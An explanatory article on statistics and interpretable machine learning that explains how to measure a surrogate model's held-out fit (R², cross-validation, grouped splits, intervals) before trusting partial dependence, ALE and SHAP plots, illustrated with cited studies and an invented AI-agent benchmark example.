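# Checking a Surrogate Model's Held-Out Fit Before Trusting Plots of Its Effects

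## What is a surrogate model, and what does a plot of its effects show?

A surrogate model is a statistical model that researchers fit to imitate a target that is harder to inspect or slower to run, such as a trained neural network, a computer simulation or the outcome of an experiment. They choose a set of input features, record the target's output for many combinations of feature values, and train the surrogate to reproduce those outputs. They then study the surrogate in the target's place, usually by plotting how its predictions change as one feature changes. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe in symbols the case where the target is itself a model. The original model f learns from data (X, y), and the surrogate learns from (X, f(X)), without using the real outcomes y.

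### Why researchers fit surrogates

One reason to use a surrogate is that the target model is opaque. A neural network that marks school essays may agree well with human markers, yet nobody can tell from its millions of internal numbers what it rewards. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) built six such markers by training DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on human marks. There was one marker for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions. They then described every essay by 61 measurable features, such as average sentence length and the share of academic words, and fitted a random forest to predict DeBERTa's score, rather than the human mark, from those features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100, each of which sorts cases through a series of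 yes-or-no questions.

Simulators, such as programs that compute the flow of air around a design, are usually slow to run. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, survey how engineers handle this. The engineers run the simulator on a limited number of designs, fit a surrogate to the results, and use the surrogate to explore the designs in between. The survey distinguishes two meanings of "surrogate". In engineering it is a fast emulator, which may be as opaque as a neural network, while in explainable AI it is usually a simple, readable stand-in for another model. The difference matters little for effect plots, because a random forest of 100 trees is too complex to read directly and needs plotting in either field.

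Researchers in machine learning keep records of which algorithm they trained, with which settings, on what kind of dataset, and how well it performed. Palar and colleagues describe "meta-models" that learn from such records to predict what will work on a new dataset. If a researcher trains the same network again from a different random start, its performance changes somewhat, so a difference between two single runs may be due only to chance. A surrogate pools all the records, so its predictions average out some of this variation.

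### How a fitted model becomes a curve

The most popular effect plot is the partial dependence plot, or PDP, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Greenwell (2017) describes in *pdp* how to compute one. The analyst copies the data, sets the feature of interest to one fixed value in every row, and averages the model's predictions. The analyst then repeats this for each of the feature's other chosen values and plots the averages.

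The three rows below illustrate this with invented numbers. The surrogate predicts an AI agent's score from two settings, temperature and step limit. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. Temperature controls how randomly the language model picks each next word, and the step limit is the maximum number of steps the agent may take.

| Run | Temperature in the data | Step limit in the data | Prediction with temperature set to 0.2 | Prediction with temperature set to 0.6 | Prediction with temperature set to 1.0 |
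|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| B | 0.6 | 20 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| C | 1.0 | 40 | 52 | 58 | 67 |
| **Average (the PDP)** | | | **46** | **50** | **54** |

To fill the column for 0.2, the analyst sets the temperature to 0.2 in all three rows, leaves each step limit unchanged, and runs the surrogate on each row. The three predictions average 46. The other two columns average 50 and 54, so the PDP is a line that rises by 8 points.

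By comparison, the surrogate predicts 40, 50 and 67 for the three runs as they actually happened. Those predictions rise by 27 points, but the runs at higher temperature were also allowed more steps, and the PDP removes that advantage. The PDP's average also hides that run A barely responds to temperature while run C gains 15 points. Six of the nine predictions are for combinations that nobody ran, such as a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 10 steps, so there are no observed results to check them against. This becomes a serious problem when features depend on one another and some combinations lie far from any data.

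An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot changes the feature's value in each case by only a small amount. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For the cases inside each interval, the method averages the change in prediction when the feature moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge. It then adds up these averages from left to right. If one interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and holds runs A and B, and another runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and holds run C, the ALE curve for the table rises by 3 points over the first interval and 9 over the second, while the PDP rises by 4 over each. The height of the ALE curve has no meaning of its own. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, advises readers of both PDPs and ALE plots to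 look at the changes along the curve.

SHAP values divide the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a toy model of disease risk whose average prediction is 20. It predicts 80 for a patient with both cough and fever, so each symptom receives 30 of the 60 points. A SHAP dependence plot shows one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. The dots spread vertically where the feature interacts with others. Without interactions, they follow the PDP, shifted up or down by a constant, as *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves for models that add up many small decision trees.

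### Scoring the imitation

Software will draw any of these plots for any model, including one that has learned nothing. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the methods produce a plausible-looking description either way and give no warning. Detecting a surrogate that has learned nothing requires a separate test of its predictions.

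That test needs held-out data, meaning cases that the analyst uses only to score the surrogate and never to fit or choose it. A flexible model can fit its training cases almost perfectly by memorising their quirks. *SAILS* (2026), a paper on detecting interactions between features, reports near-perfect scores for its surrogates on their own training data, but takes these only as a sign that the surrogates are flexible enough, because such scores cannot detect overfitting. The simplest way to split the data is to set aside a random fifth or quarter of the cases.

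The usual score is held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the target's output for held-out case i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for it, and ȳ is the mean of the target's outputs. The numerator is the surrogate's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from always predicting ȳ.

Suppose three held-out cases have scores of 40, 50 and 60. Predicting the mean, 50, for all of them gives a squared error of 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. A surrogate that predicts 45, 50 and 55 has an error of 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does only as well as predicting the mean, so using the features has not improved its predictions. A negative R² means it does worse than the mean, and there is no lower limit. For example, a surrogate that predicts the scores in reverse order, 60, 50 and 40, has an error of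 800 and an R² of −3.

Hemenway and Wolfe held out a random 20% of the essays, on which their six forests had R² values between 0.81 and 0.95. The 61 features were therefore enough to reproduce 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores on essays not used to fit the forests.

### From the plot to the world

People who look at an effect plot generally want to know about the world, or at least about the target. They have to infer this, because the plot describes the surrogate, the surrogate approximates the target, and the target may or may not reflect the wider world.

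The plot is computed from the surrogate's own predictions, so there is little doubt that it describes the surrogate. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls the relationship in a PDP causal for the model, because the analyst changes the feature and measures what happens to the prediction. It adds that the relationship need not be causal in the real world.

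Held-out R² measures how closely a surrogate reproduces the target model's outputs on data not used to fit the surrogate. Hemenway and Wolfe note that their SHAP values explain the forest, and bear on DeBERTa only to the extent that the forest reproduces DeBERTa's scores. They therefore interpreted nothing until they had compared the forest with three simpler summaries of the same features. The simpler summaries had R² values from 0.26 to 0.86, even though they were scored on the same essays used to fit them, which inflates R². Had the researchers started with whichever summary was easiest to read, they might have published an interpretation of a model that missed most of the variation in DeBERTa's scores.

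*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares SHAP values across several surrogates of one simulator, a version of Thomas Schelling's segregation model in which simulated residents move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them. The surrogates fell into two groups with different patterns of important features. At most one of these patterns could be faithful to the simulator. The researchers concluded that in most cases their explanations described the surrogate and not the Schelling model.

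When a surrogate's target is another model's output, held-out R² measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches that model. It doesn't measure whether the model's outputs reflect the world, so a surrogate can have high fidelity to a bad model. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore use a different statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, to report DeBERTa's agreement with the human markers. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and DeBERTa's ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a larger gap between fidelity and predictive accuracy. Some surrogates matched a neural network closely but missed whatever made it better than simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the real outcome worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

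For a simulator, the same question is whether the simulated wing or city behaves like a real one. In an experiment, the target is already a measured outcome, so the remaining question is whether results from the test conditions hold under other conditions.

### An invented example: one agent, 400 configurations

In this made-up example, a team wants to know which settings help an AI agent on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. There are six settings: the temperature, the step limit, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the length of the instructions, the number of past steps the agent's memory holds, and the number of retries after an error. The team generates 400 configurations by drawing a random value for each setting independently, with temperatures spread evenly between 0 and 1. It runs the agent under each configuration, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

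The team then fits a random forest to 300 randomly chosen configurations to predict the score from the six settings, and holds out the other 100. It draws a PDP for each setting. ALE plots should look much the same, since Grömping notes that the methods give comparable results when settings vary independently, as they do here.

The curve for temperature rises. To measure the rise, the team takes the curve's height at each configuration's temperature and computes the standard deviation of those heights, which is 3 points. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a measure of this kind as a rough gauge of a feature's importance, on which a flat curve scores zero. If the curve were a straight line, a standard deviation of 3 would mean a climb of about 10 points between a temperature of 0 and a temperature of 1, as much as the standard deviation of the scores themselves. So far, the team knows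 only that the forest predicts higher scores at higher temperatures, not that higher temperature makes the agent better. It has not yet compared any of the forest's predictions with the 100 scores it held out.

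## How should held-out fit be measured?

The team with the AI agent fitted a forest to 300 configurations and held out 100 scores. Computing R² on those scores takes one line of code. It is harder to make sure that the held-out cases are really new to the surrogate and to know how far off the R² could be.

### Training R² and held-out R²

A random forest can fit its training cases well even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the agent's scores were unrelated to any setting. Each tree trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the 300 configurations, and a tree grown to full depth reproduces every score in its resample. The forest's prediction for a training configuration is therefore about 63% that configuration's own score and 37% an estimate from other configurations. This leaves an error of about 37% of the score's distance from the mean, or 14% once squared, and noise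 in the estimate adds a little more. Training R² is about 0.85, while the same forest's R² on held-out configurations would be about zero or slightly below.

Molnar and colleagues show the same gap on simulated data with known true effects. They generated outcomes from the formula X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂ plus noise, and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, another flexible type of model. The forest's PDPs were jagged, especially at the ends of each feature's range, despite its low training error. Its error on test data was much higher. The linear model did badly on both sets, while the support vector machine did well on both and its PDPs came closest to the true curves.

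### Ways to hold data out

With a single split, the team scores the same forest that it will plot, as long as it doesn't refit the forest afterwards. But the forest can't train on the 100 held-out configurations, and the score is based on only those 100. Molnar and colleagues recommend a single split for larger datasets and cross-validation, repeated if necessary, for small ones.

In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides the 400 configurations into five groups of 80. It fits a forest to four groups, predicts the fifth, and rotates until every configuration has one prediction from a forest that did not train on it. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, advise pooling all the squared errors into one R². Taking the mean of each fold's R² instead gives a score that is too low on average, because a small fold can by chance contain nearly equal outcomes, and dividing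 by their tiny variance produces a very negative R². Hawinkel and colleagues also point out that a cross-validated R² describes models trained on similar datasets in general, not one particular model. If the team then plots the effects of a forest refitted to all 400 configurations, it is assuming that this forest is typical.

Random forests allow out-of-bag scoring, which takes less computation than cross-validation. Each tree's resample leaves out about 37% of the configurations, so the team can predict each configuration using only the trees that did not train on it. *Integrating forest inventory and analysis data into a LIDAR-based carbon monitoring system*, a study that estimates forest biomass from laser scans, uses out-of-bag errors to reduce the need for cross-validation. Out-of-bag scoring works well when the rows are independent, but the resampling ignores any groups among them.

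Any of these scores tends to overstate the surrogate's fit if the team also uses it to choose the surrogate. If the team tries 50 versions of the forest and keeps the one that does best on the 100 held-out configurations, that version's score is partly luck. To avoid this, the team needs either a third set of cases for choosing the version or nested resampling, in which an inner round of cross-validation chooses the version and an outer round scores it on cases the inner round didn't use.

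In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this with only six families of language models. They wanted to find a small set of benchmark tasks that could predict a new family's results on the remaining tasks. To evaluate a candidate set, they reserved one family for development and another for testing, repeated this for all 30 possible pairings, and averaged the scores.

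### Keeping related cases together

Suppose the team had run each of its 400 configurations five times, giving 2,000 rows, and held out a random quarter of them. More than 99% of the held-out runs would share a configuration with at least one training run. A forest could then predict a held-out run's score from the usual score of its configuration in the training data.

The effect on R² can be large. Suppose the scores have a variance of 100, with 80 between configurations and 20 between runs of the same configuration, and the differences between configurations follow no pattern in the settings. A surrogate that predicts each held-out run from the average of the other four has a squared error of 20 + 20/4 = 25, so its R² is 0.75. On new configurations, its R² would be about zero. The team therefore needs to keep all five runs of a configuration on the same side of the split. Test questions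 generated from one template, such as arithmetic problems that differ only in the names and numbers, also need to stay together because their text statistics are almost identical.

Ye and colleagues measured how much a random split overstates a surrogate's fit. Using about 56,000 records from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they predicted a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. R² exceeded 0.95 on a random split. They note that predicting a result with two worked examples is easy when the training data include the same model's results on the same task with one and with three. R² fell to 0.86 when they tested on combinations of model family and task that were absent from the training data.

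A disputed result in chemistry shows a larger drop. Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, used a random forest to predict a reaction's yield from computed properties of its ingredients. The data covered nearly every combination of 15 aryl halides, 23 additives, four catalysts and three bases, so a randomly held-out reaction closely resembled many in the training data. Probst, Schwaller and Reymond (2022), in *Reaction classification and yield prediction using the differential reaction fingerprint DRFP*, report that the forest's R² was 0.92 on a random split, but 0.80, 0.77, 0.64 and 0.54 on four test sets of reactions whose additives were absent from training.

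Chuang and Keiser, in *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"*, objected that the experiment could not distinguish chemical properties from random numbers. According to the review *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, they reached an R² of 0.91 on the random split with random features. Random numbers contain no chemistry, but they identify each ingredient as well as a name would, so a forest can learn the usual yield for each one. Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, in their *Response to Comment*, replied that the chemical properties did significantly better in out-of-sample predictions. They defended the properties well, but in doing so conceded that the random split was the wrong test of them.

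Cases can also be related by location. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used a random forest to predict the biomass of central African forest from satellite and environmental data. Its R² was 0.53 under random cross-validation but 0.14 when they held out whole regions. A model given only map coordinates did about as well as the original, which suggests that the satellite and environmental features served mainly to identify the location.

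Flexible models gain most from this kind of leakage. In *From static supply to time-weighted path-based dynamic blue-green exposure*, a study of walking in Tianjin, a random forest's R² fell from 0.114 to 0.051 when the researchers held out areas instead of random cases, while a linear regression's stayed at about 0.03. A random split can therefore exaggerate a complicated surrogate's advantage over a simple one.

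A random split is still correct for some purposes. *Soil carbon in the world's tidal marshes* explains that random folds test prediction within the clusters where data exist, and that testing prediction beyond them requires holding out spatial units. The agent team drew each configuration independently and ran it once, so a random split is suitable if the team only wants to describe configurations within the same ranges. To claim that the effect of temperature carries over to other language models, the team would have to run several models and hold out all the runs from some of them.

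### How precise is the score?

An R² from 100 cases is an estimate, and its uncertainty is often large. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error by treating R² as one minus a ratio of two uncertain averages: the surrogate's mean squared error, MSE, and that of predicting the mean, MST. Their method, which extends to a separate test set, gives

Var(R²) ≈ (1 − R²)² × [Var(MSE)/MSE² + Var(MST)/MST² − 2 Cov(MSE, MST)/(MSE × MST)]

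If the predictions and errors are roughly normal and unrelated to each other, the first two terms in the brackets are each about 2/n for n test cases, and the last is 4(1 − R²)/n. The standard error then simplifies to 2(1 − R²)√(R²/n), which gives these 95% intervals:

| Held-out R² | Interval with 100 test cases | Interval with 400 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
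| 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The simplified formula fails when R² is close to zero, because the width of its interval shrinks to zero too. A bootstrap does not assume normality. The team draws 100 cases with replacement from its 100 held-out cases, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes R² from their existing predictions. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the cases come in groups, such as repeated runs, it should draw whole groups.

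Cross-validated scores need more care because the folds share training data, so their errors are not independent. Hawinkel and colleagues bootstrapped the whole procedure, refitting the model each time, and found that the resulting intervals were too narrow in some simulations. In their data on 62 rapeseed plants, gene activity predicted the number of seeds with an R² of 0.42. The bootstrap interval was 0.21 to 0.63, while the interval from their standard error was 0.03 to 0.82. Gene activity predicted leaf width with an R² of 0.72, but with so few plants this was not significantly higher than 0.42.

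### The same error can give a different R²

R² also depends on how much the test cases vary. Suppose a surrogate has a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 5 points. If the held-out scores have a standard deviation of 10, R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. If the standard deviation is 6, R² is 1 − 25/36 = 0.31, and if it is 5, R² is zero. The predictions are equally accurate in all three cases, but R² compares them with always predicting the mean, which gives smaller errors when the scores vary less.

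In *Land use change reshaped soil carbon dynamics in Northern China*, R² fell from 0.81–0.89 on the training data to 0.46–0.62 on the validation data, although RMSE rose by only 5% to 33%. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to a narrower range of values in the validation set. The arithmetic partly supports this. A 33% rise in RMSE raises the squared error by 77%, which would lower an R² of 0.81 to 0.66, so the rest of the fall must come from the smaller variance. For the same reason, Ye and colleagues caution against comparing R² between subgroups of test cases. Reporting RMSE and the standard deviation of the held-out outcomes alongside R² lets readers see whether the error or the spread of outcomes has changed.

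### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a model that outputs labels, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) measures fidelity as the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same label as the model. This share needs a baseline. If the model outputs "yes" in 90% of cases, a surrogate that always outputs "yes" agrees with it 90% of the time. A surrogate with 92% agreement removes only a fifth of the baseline's 10% disagreement, and 0.2 is the figure to compare with an R².

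Comparing a model's accuracy on the real outcome with its surrogate's doesn't show how closely the surrogate matches the model. Both can be right 80% of the time and still disagree on 40% of cases, if they never make mistakes on the same case.

If the target model outputs a probability, the analyst can compute the ordinary R² on the probabilities. The formula also works when the target is a single pass or fail, coded as 1 or 0, and the surrogate predicts the chance of a pass, but good surrogates then get low scores. If half the configurations pass 30% of the time and the other half 70%, a surrogate that predicts these rates exactly has an expected squared error of 0.21 against a variance of 0.25, so its R² is only 0.16.

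### Surrogates for a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. The analyst generates many variations of a single input, records the target model's output for each, and fits a simple surrogate to those outputs. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a version in which a variation at distance d from the original input has weight exp(−d²/2ν²), where the bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight fades with distance. A matching R² applies the same weights to the squared terms in its numerator and denominator, so it mostly reflects fit near the original input. Scoring a fresh variation requires only one more run of the target model, so there is little reason to score the surrogate on the variations used to fit it.

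Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this local error generally does not vanish, however many variations the analyst generates. For data in tables, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and the surrogate uses only whether a variation falls in the same bin as the original input. With one feature, the surrogate's prediction for the original input is therefore a weighted average of the target's outputs across the bin, which equals the target's output for that input only if the input lies at the bin's weighted centre. With several features, the errors can also cancel out by coincidence. The proof assumes normally distributed variations and a linear target, so the error arises even for a target that a linear surrogate would match perfectly if it had access to the raw features.

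The bandwidth also affects the surrogate's coefficients. For the target 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a bandwidth of 1. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured the local R² of linear LIME surrogates for a neural network on eight datasets, weighting all variations equally. The averages ranged from 0.24 for images of digits to 0.89 for a diabetes dataset. Yet the explanations barely changed when they repeated the procedure with new random variations (similarity scores were at least 0.98 out of 1), so getting the same explanation every time is no evidence that the surrogate fits.

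### Surrogates over subsets

Some surrogates predict what happens when only part of something is present, such as some sentences of a prompt or some sources of training data. Each feature is 1 if a part is included and 0 if it is left out, and the held-out cases are subsets that the analyst did not use for fitting. When there are few parts, random sampling will draw some subsets more than once, and all copies of a subset have to be on the same side of the split between fitting and held-out data.

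In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each contributor of training images adds to an image generator's quality. Retraining their smallest generator on one subset of contributors took almost four hours, so they approximated each retrained generator by sampling from the one trained on all contributors' images, using only the included contributors' prompts. This took about 11 minutes. They then fitted boosted decision trees to the results and calculated each contributor's SHAP value from the trees.

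To test these values, they drew 100 new subsets, each containing half the contributors, and this time retrained or fine-tuned the generator on each one. They summed the SHAP values of the contributors in each subset and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the measured quality. A rank correlation of 100% means the two orderings agree perfectly. The correlation was 79.7% for one quality measure on small photographs, where the best competing method reached 48.3%, but only 32.4% for the diversity of generated fashion images.

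This test is demanding because it compares the final explanation with real retraining, which checks the sampling shortcut, the trees and the summing of SHAP values together. A low score could therefore come from any of the three. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so the score would be the same if every SHAP value were half its proper size. It can support a claim that one group of contributors adds more than another, but not a claim about how much more.

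## How can a surrogate that predicts badly still draw a convincing effect?

Effect plots use only the surrogate's predictions, so they can look just as convincing when those predictions are wrong. For example, suppose the agent's scores were unrelated to all six settings, and the team used a simple surrogate that divides the temperature range into ten equal bands, each with about 30 of the 300 training configurations, and predicts the average score in each band. These averages would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 10/√30, or about 1.8 points. The highest of ten such averages is typically 5.6 points above the lowest, so the PDP would show a best and a worst temperature several points apart. On held-out configurations, the surrogate's expected squared error would be about 103, compared with 100 for always predicting the mean, so its R² would be about −0.03.

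Molnar and colleagues produced the same result with XGBoost, a popular program for fitting boosted decision trees. They drew 20 features and an outcome independently at random, so no feature could help predict the outcome. With a small training set and default settings, XGBoost fitted the noise, and SHAP values showed that the model's predictions depended on several features. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error on the real outcomes rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the test cases. By this measure, none of the 20 features mattered.

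The model used the features, but using them did not help it predict, so it would be a mistake to read the SHAP values as a finding about the outcome.

An explanation can describe a model well even if the model predicts badly. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of three types of model on 32 datasets. They scored each explanation's faithfulness by altering features and checking whether the prediction changed most for the ones the explanation rated important, with 1 meaning complete agreement. They measured the models' accuracy by F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases. On cases that every model classified correctly, one common way of estimating SHAP values had an average faithfulness of 0.57 for models with an F1 of 50–55% and 0.28 for models above 95%. The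 researchers suspect that the datasets with high F1 were more complex, so this doesn't show that bad models are easier to explain. But an explanation's faithfulness to a model is no evidence that the model is accurate.

### Memorised noise in SHAP values

SHAP values have to add up to the prediction. For any configuration of the agent,

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₆

where φ₁ to φ₆ are the SHAP values of the six settings. The equation has no term for error, so any noise in the prediction ends up in the settings' SHAP values.

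In the previous section's forest, which was trained on meaningless scores, a training configuration's own score made up about 63% of its prediction. If the average score is 50 and one configuration scored 60 by luck, the forest predicts about 56 for it, 6 points above average. SHAP then divides those 6 points among temperature, step limit and the other settings, although none of them had any effect. The prediction for a held-out configuration would usually be closer to 50, because it contains none of that configuration's own luck, only some of the luck of similar training configurations.

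Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, examined a random forest that used age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, an arbitrary number, to predict which Titanic passengers survived. SHAP gave the ID some of the credit for the predictions, while permutation importance did not.

Loecher also simulated 120 cases with a random yes-or-no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. SHAP assigned much more importance to the continuous feature and those with many categories. A tree splits at the cut that best separates its training cases. A feature with two categories has only one cut, while a continuous feature with 120 distinct values has 119, and the best of 119 useless cuts is likely to separate the cases well by chance. In the agent example, temperature has a different value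 in almost every configuration, so it would tend to receive more false importance than the number of retries, which takes only a few values.

Calculating SHAP values only on cases that a tree did not train on was not enough to fix the Titanic result. The passenger ID lost its credit only when Loecher also brought the real outcomes back into the calculation, by multiplying each SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging.

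But using real outcomes does not solve every problem. In a harder simulation with 1,000 cases, only 5 of 50 features mattered. Loecher scored each method by how often it ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.66 and permutation importance 0.65. The best method tested, a corrected measure of how much each feature improves the trees' splits, scored 0.92.

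Researchers are still working on corrections. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes one that shrinks the SHAP values from training data according to how well they agree with those from held-out data. The paper proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It calculates a range for each SHAP value and uses the lower magnitude, which reduced the importance of uninformative features with many distinct values without splitting the data further.

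Features can receive more false credit in some cases than in others. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random numbers to several datasets, up to ten for every original feature. The random columns received a larger share of the SHAP values in cases where the model was most uncertain. An average over all cases can therefore hide individual explanations that consist largely of noise.

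Suppressing noise can also suppress real effects. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression* (2025) compared several methods on small simulated samples. Random forests and HorseRule, a rule-based method, showed effects for features that had none. The paper's own method, RuleSHAP, identified the noise better but missed a real, purely nonlinear effect that the other two recovered better.

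### What averaging removes

A single decision tree's predictions jump at every split. A PDP averages over all the trees and all the rows of data, so the jumps blend into a gentler curve. Because the smoothness comes from averaging, even a surrogate fitted to noise can produce a smooth curve.

Averaging does remove some real error. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, divide a curve's expected squared error at a given feature value into three parts:

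squared error = bias² + model variance + estimation variance

Bias is the average error over many refits of the surrogate to new datasets. Model variance is how much the curve changes from one refit to the next. Estimation variance comes from averaging over a limited number of rows. For a PDP, Heiß and colleagues prove that the model variance is at most the average variance of the individual predictions, so a curve can be steadier than the predictions it averages.

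More rows reduce only the estimation variance. With enough rows, the team would get a very precise estimate of a bad surrogate's average predictions. For the same reason, an uncertainty band made by resampling the rows without refitting the surrogate can be narrow around a wrong curve.

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors in simulations where they knew the true curves. In one, the outcome was X₁ + X₂²/2 + X₁X₂ plus noise, and two other features had no effect. They fitted XGBoost to 1,250 cases, once with carefully tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit, and repeated this 30 times on new data. The variance of the PDP for X₂ was 0.014 with the tuned settings and 0.226, 16 times as large, with the overfitting ones.

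For an irrelevant feature, the PDP was much more accurate than the ALE curve. Even for the overfitted model, the PDP typically missed the true flat line by only about 0.04, while the ALE curve missed by about 0.29. The outcome had a standard deviation of about 2.3. The researchers computed both curves on 250 held-out cases. The PDP averaged over all 250 at every point, but the ALE plot divided them among about 100 intervals, so each step of its curve was an average over two or three cases.

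These results are reassuring about PDPs, but the conditions were favourable. Noise made up only about 4% of the outcome's variance, so even the overfitted model had a strong pattern to learn. A surrogate fitted to a noisy benchmark may have a much weaker one.

Many analysts draw their plots on held-out rows to guard against overfitting. Heiß and colleagues found that this made little difference to the bias, and the smaller number of rows made the curves more variable. Changing the rows doesn't change the surrogate or the noise it has fitted. Fitting five surrogates by cross-validation and averaging their curves worked better, cutting the variance of the overfitted PDP for X₂ from 0.226 to 0.129. Each surrogate fits partly different noise, so averaging cancels some of it but doesn't remove any bias that all five share.

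### Surrogates that are too simple

Underfitting produces this kind of shared bias. In the earlier simulation by Molnar and colleagues with the formula X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂, the linear regression fit poorly, but its PDPs were clean straight lines.

The true PDPs follow from the formula. Averaging over X₂ gives a parabola for X₁, x₁² − 5m₂x₁ plus a constant, where m₂ is the mean of X₂. Averaging over X₁ gives a straight line for X₂, (1 − 5m₁)x₂ plus a constant, where m₁ is the mean of X₁. The simulation also included a third feature that does not appear in the formula, so its true PDP is flat.

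| Feature | True PDP | Linear regression (underfitted) | Random forest (overfitted) | Support vector machine (good fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Parabola | Straight line | Jagged | Closest to the true curve |
| X₂ | Straight line | Straight line | Jagged | Closest to the true curve |
| X₃ | Flat | Straight line | Jagged | Closest to the true curve |

The forest's wiggles appeared even for X₃, which has no effect. The linear regression could not fit the parabola's curve. If X₁ and X₂ were spread evenly around zero, the best straight line through the parabola would be flat, and X₁ would appear in the plot to have no effect.

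Wiggles in a curve can make a careful reader suspicious, but a straight line gives no such warning, even when the surrogate underfits. The line may also hardly change if the analyst refits the surrogate to new data, so checking that a curve is stable can expose overfitting but not underfitting. Held-out R² can expose both, since both make predictions worse.

### How the axis enlarges a small curve

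Plotting software usually scales the vertical axis to fit the curve, so a rise of 0.3 points fills the frame just as a rise of 10 points does. Readers can tell them apart only by the numbers on the axis.

Readers do not fully correct for the range of the vertical axis. In the experiments of *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019), people judged the same effect to be larger when the axis covered a narrower range. This happened with both line charts and bar charts, even when the bar charts visibly marked the axis as broken. How large an effect ought to look depends on the subject, so the paper does not conclude that every axis must start at zero. In the agent's case, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so a rise of 0.3 points is tiny, however steep the curve looks.

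Small curves can mislead even when the surrogate is good. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, whose segregation model appeared earlier, also studies a simulator of a 150-passenger hybrid-electric aircraft. The simulator predicts fuel mass from 12 design variables, such as wing sweep angle and electrical system layout. The researchers ran it on 1,000 designs and fitted a surrogate to 300 of them. The surrogate's RMSE on the 700 held-out designs was only 1.42%.

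Four variables each contributed less than 1% of the total importance. Three described the horizontal tail, and the fourth was the take-off distance used to size the aircraft. The PDPs for variables with negligible influence sometimes rose over one part of the range and fell over another. The researchers judged these shapes to be "likely surrogate artefacts" and warned readers not to interpret them. They also distrusted the apparent interactions between such variables and others.

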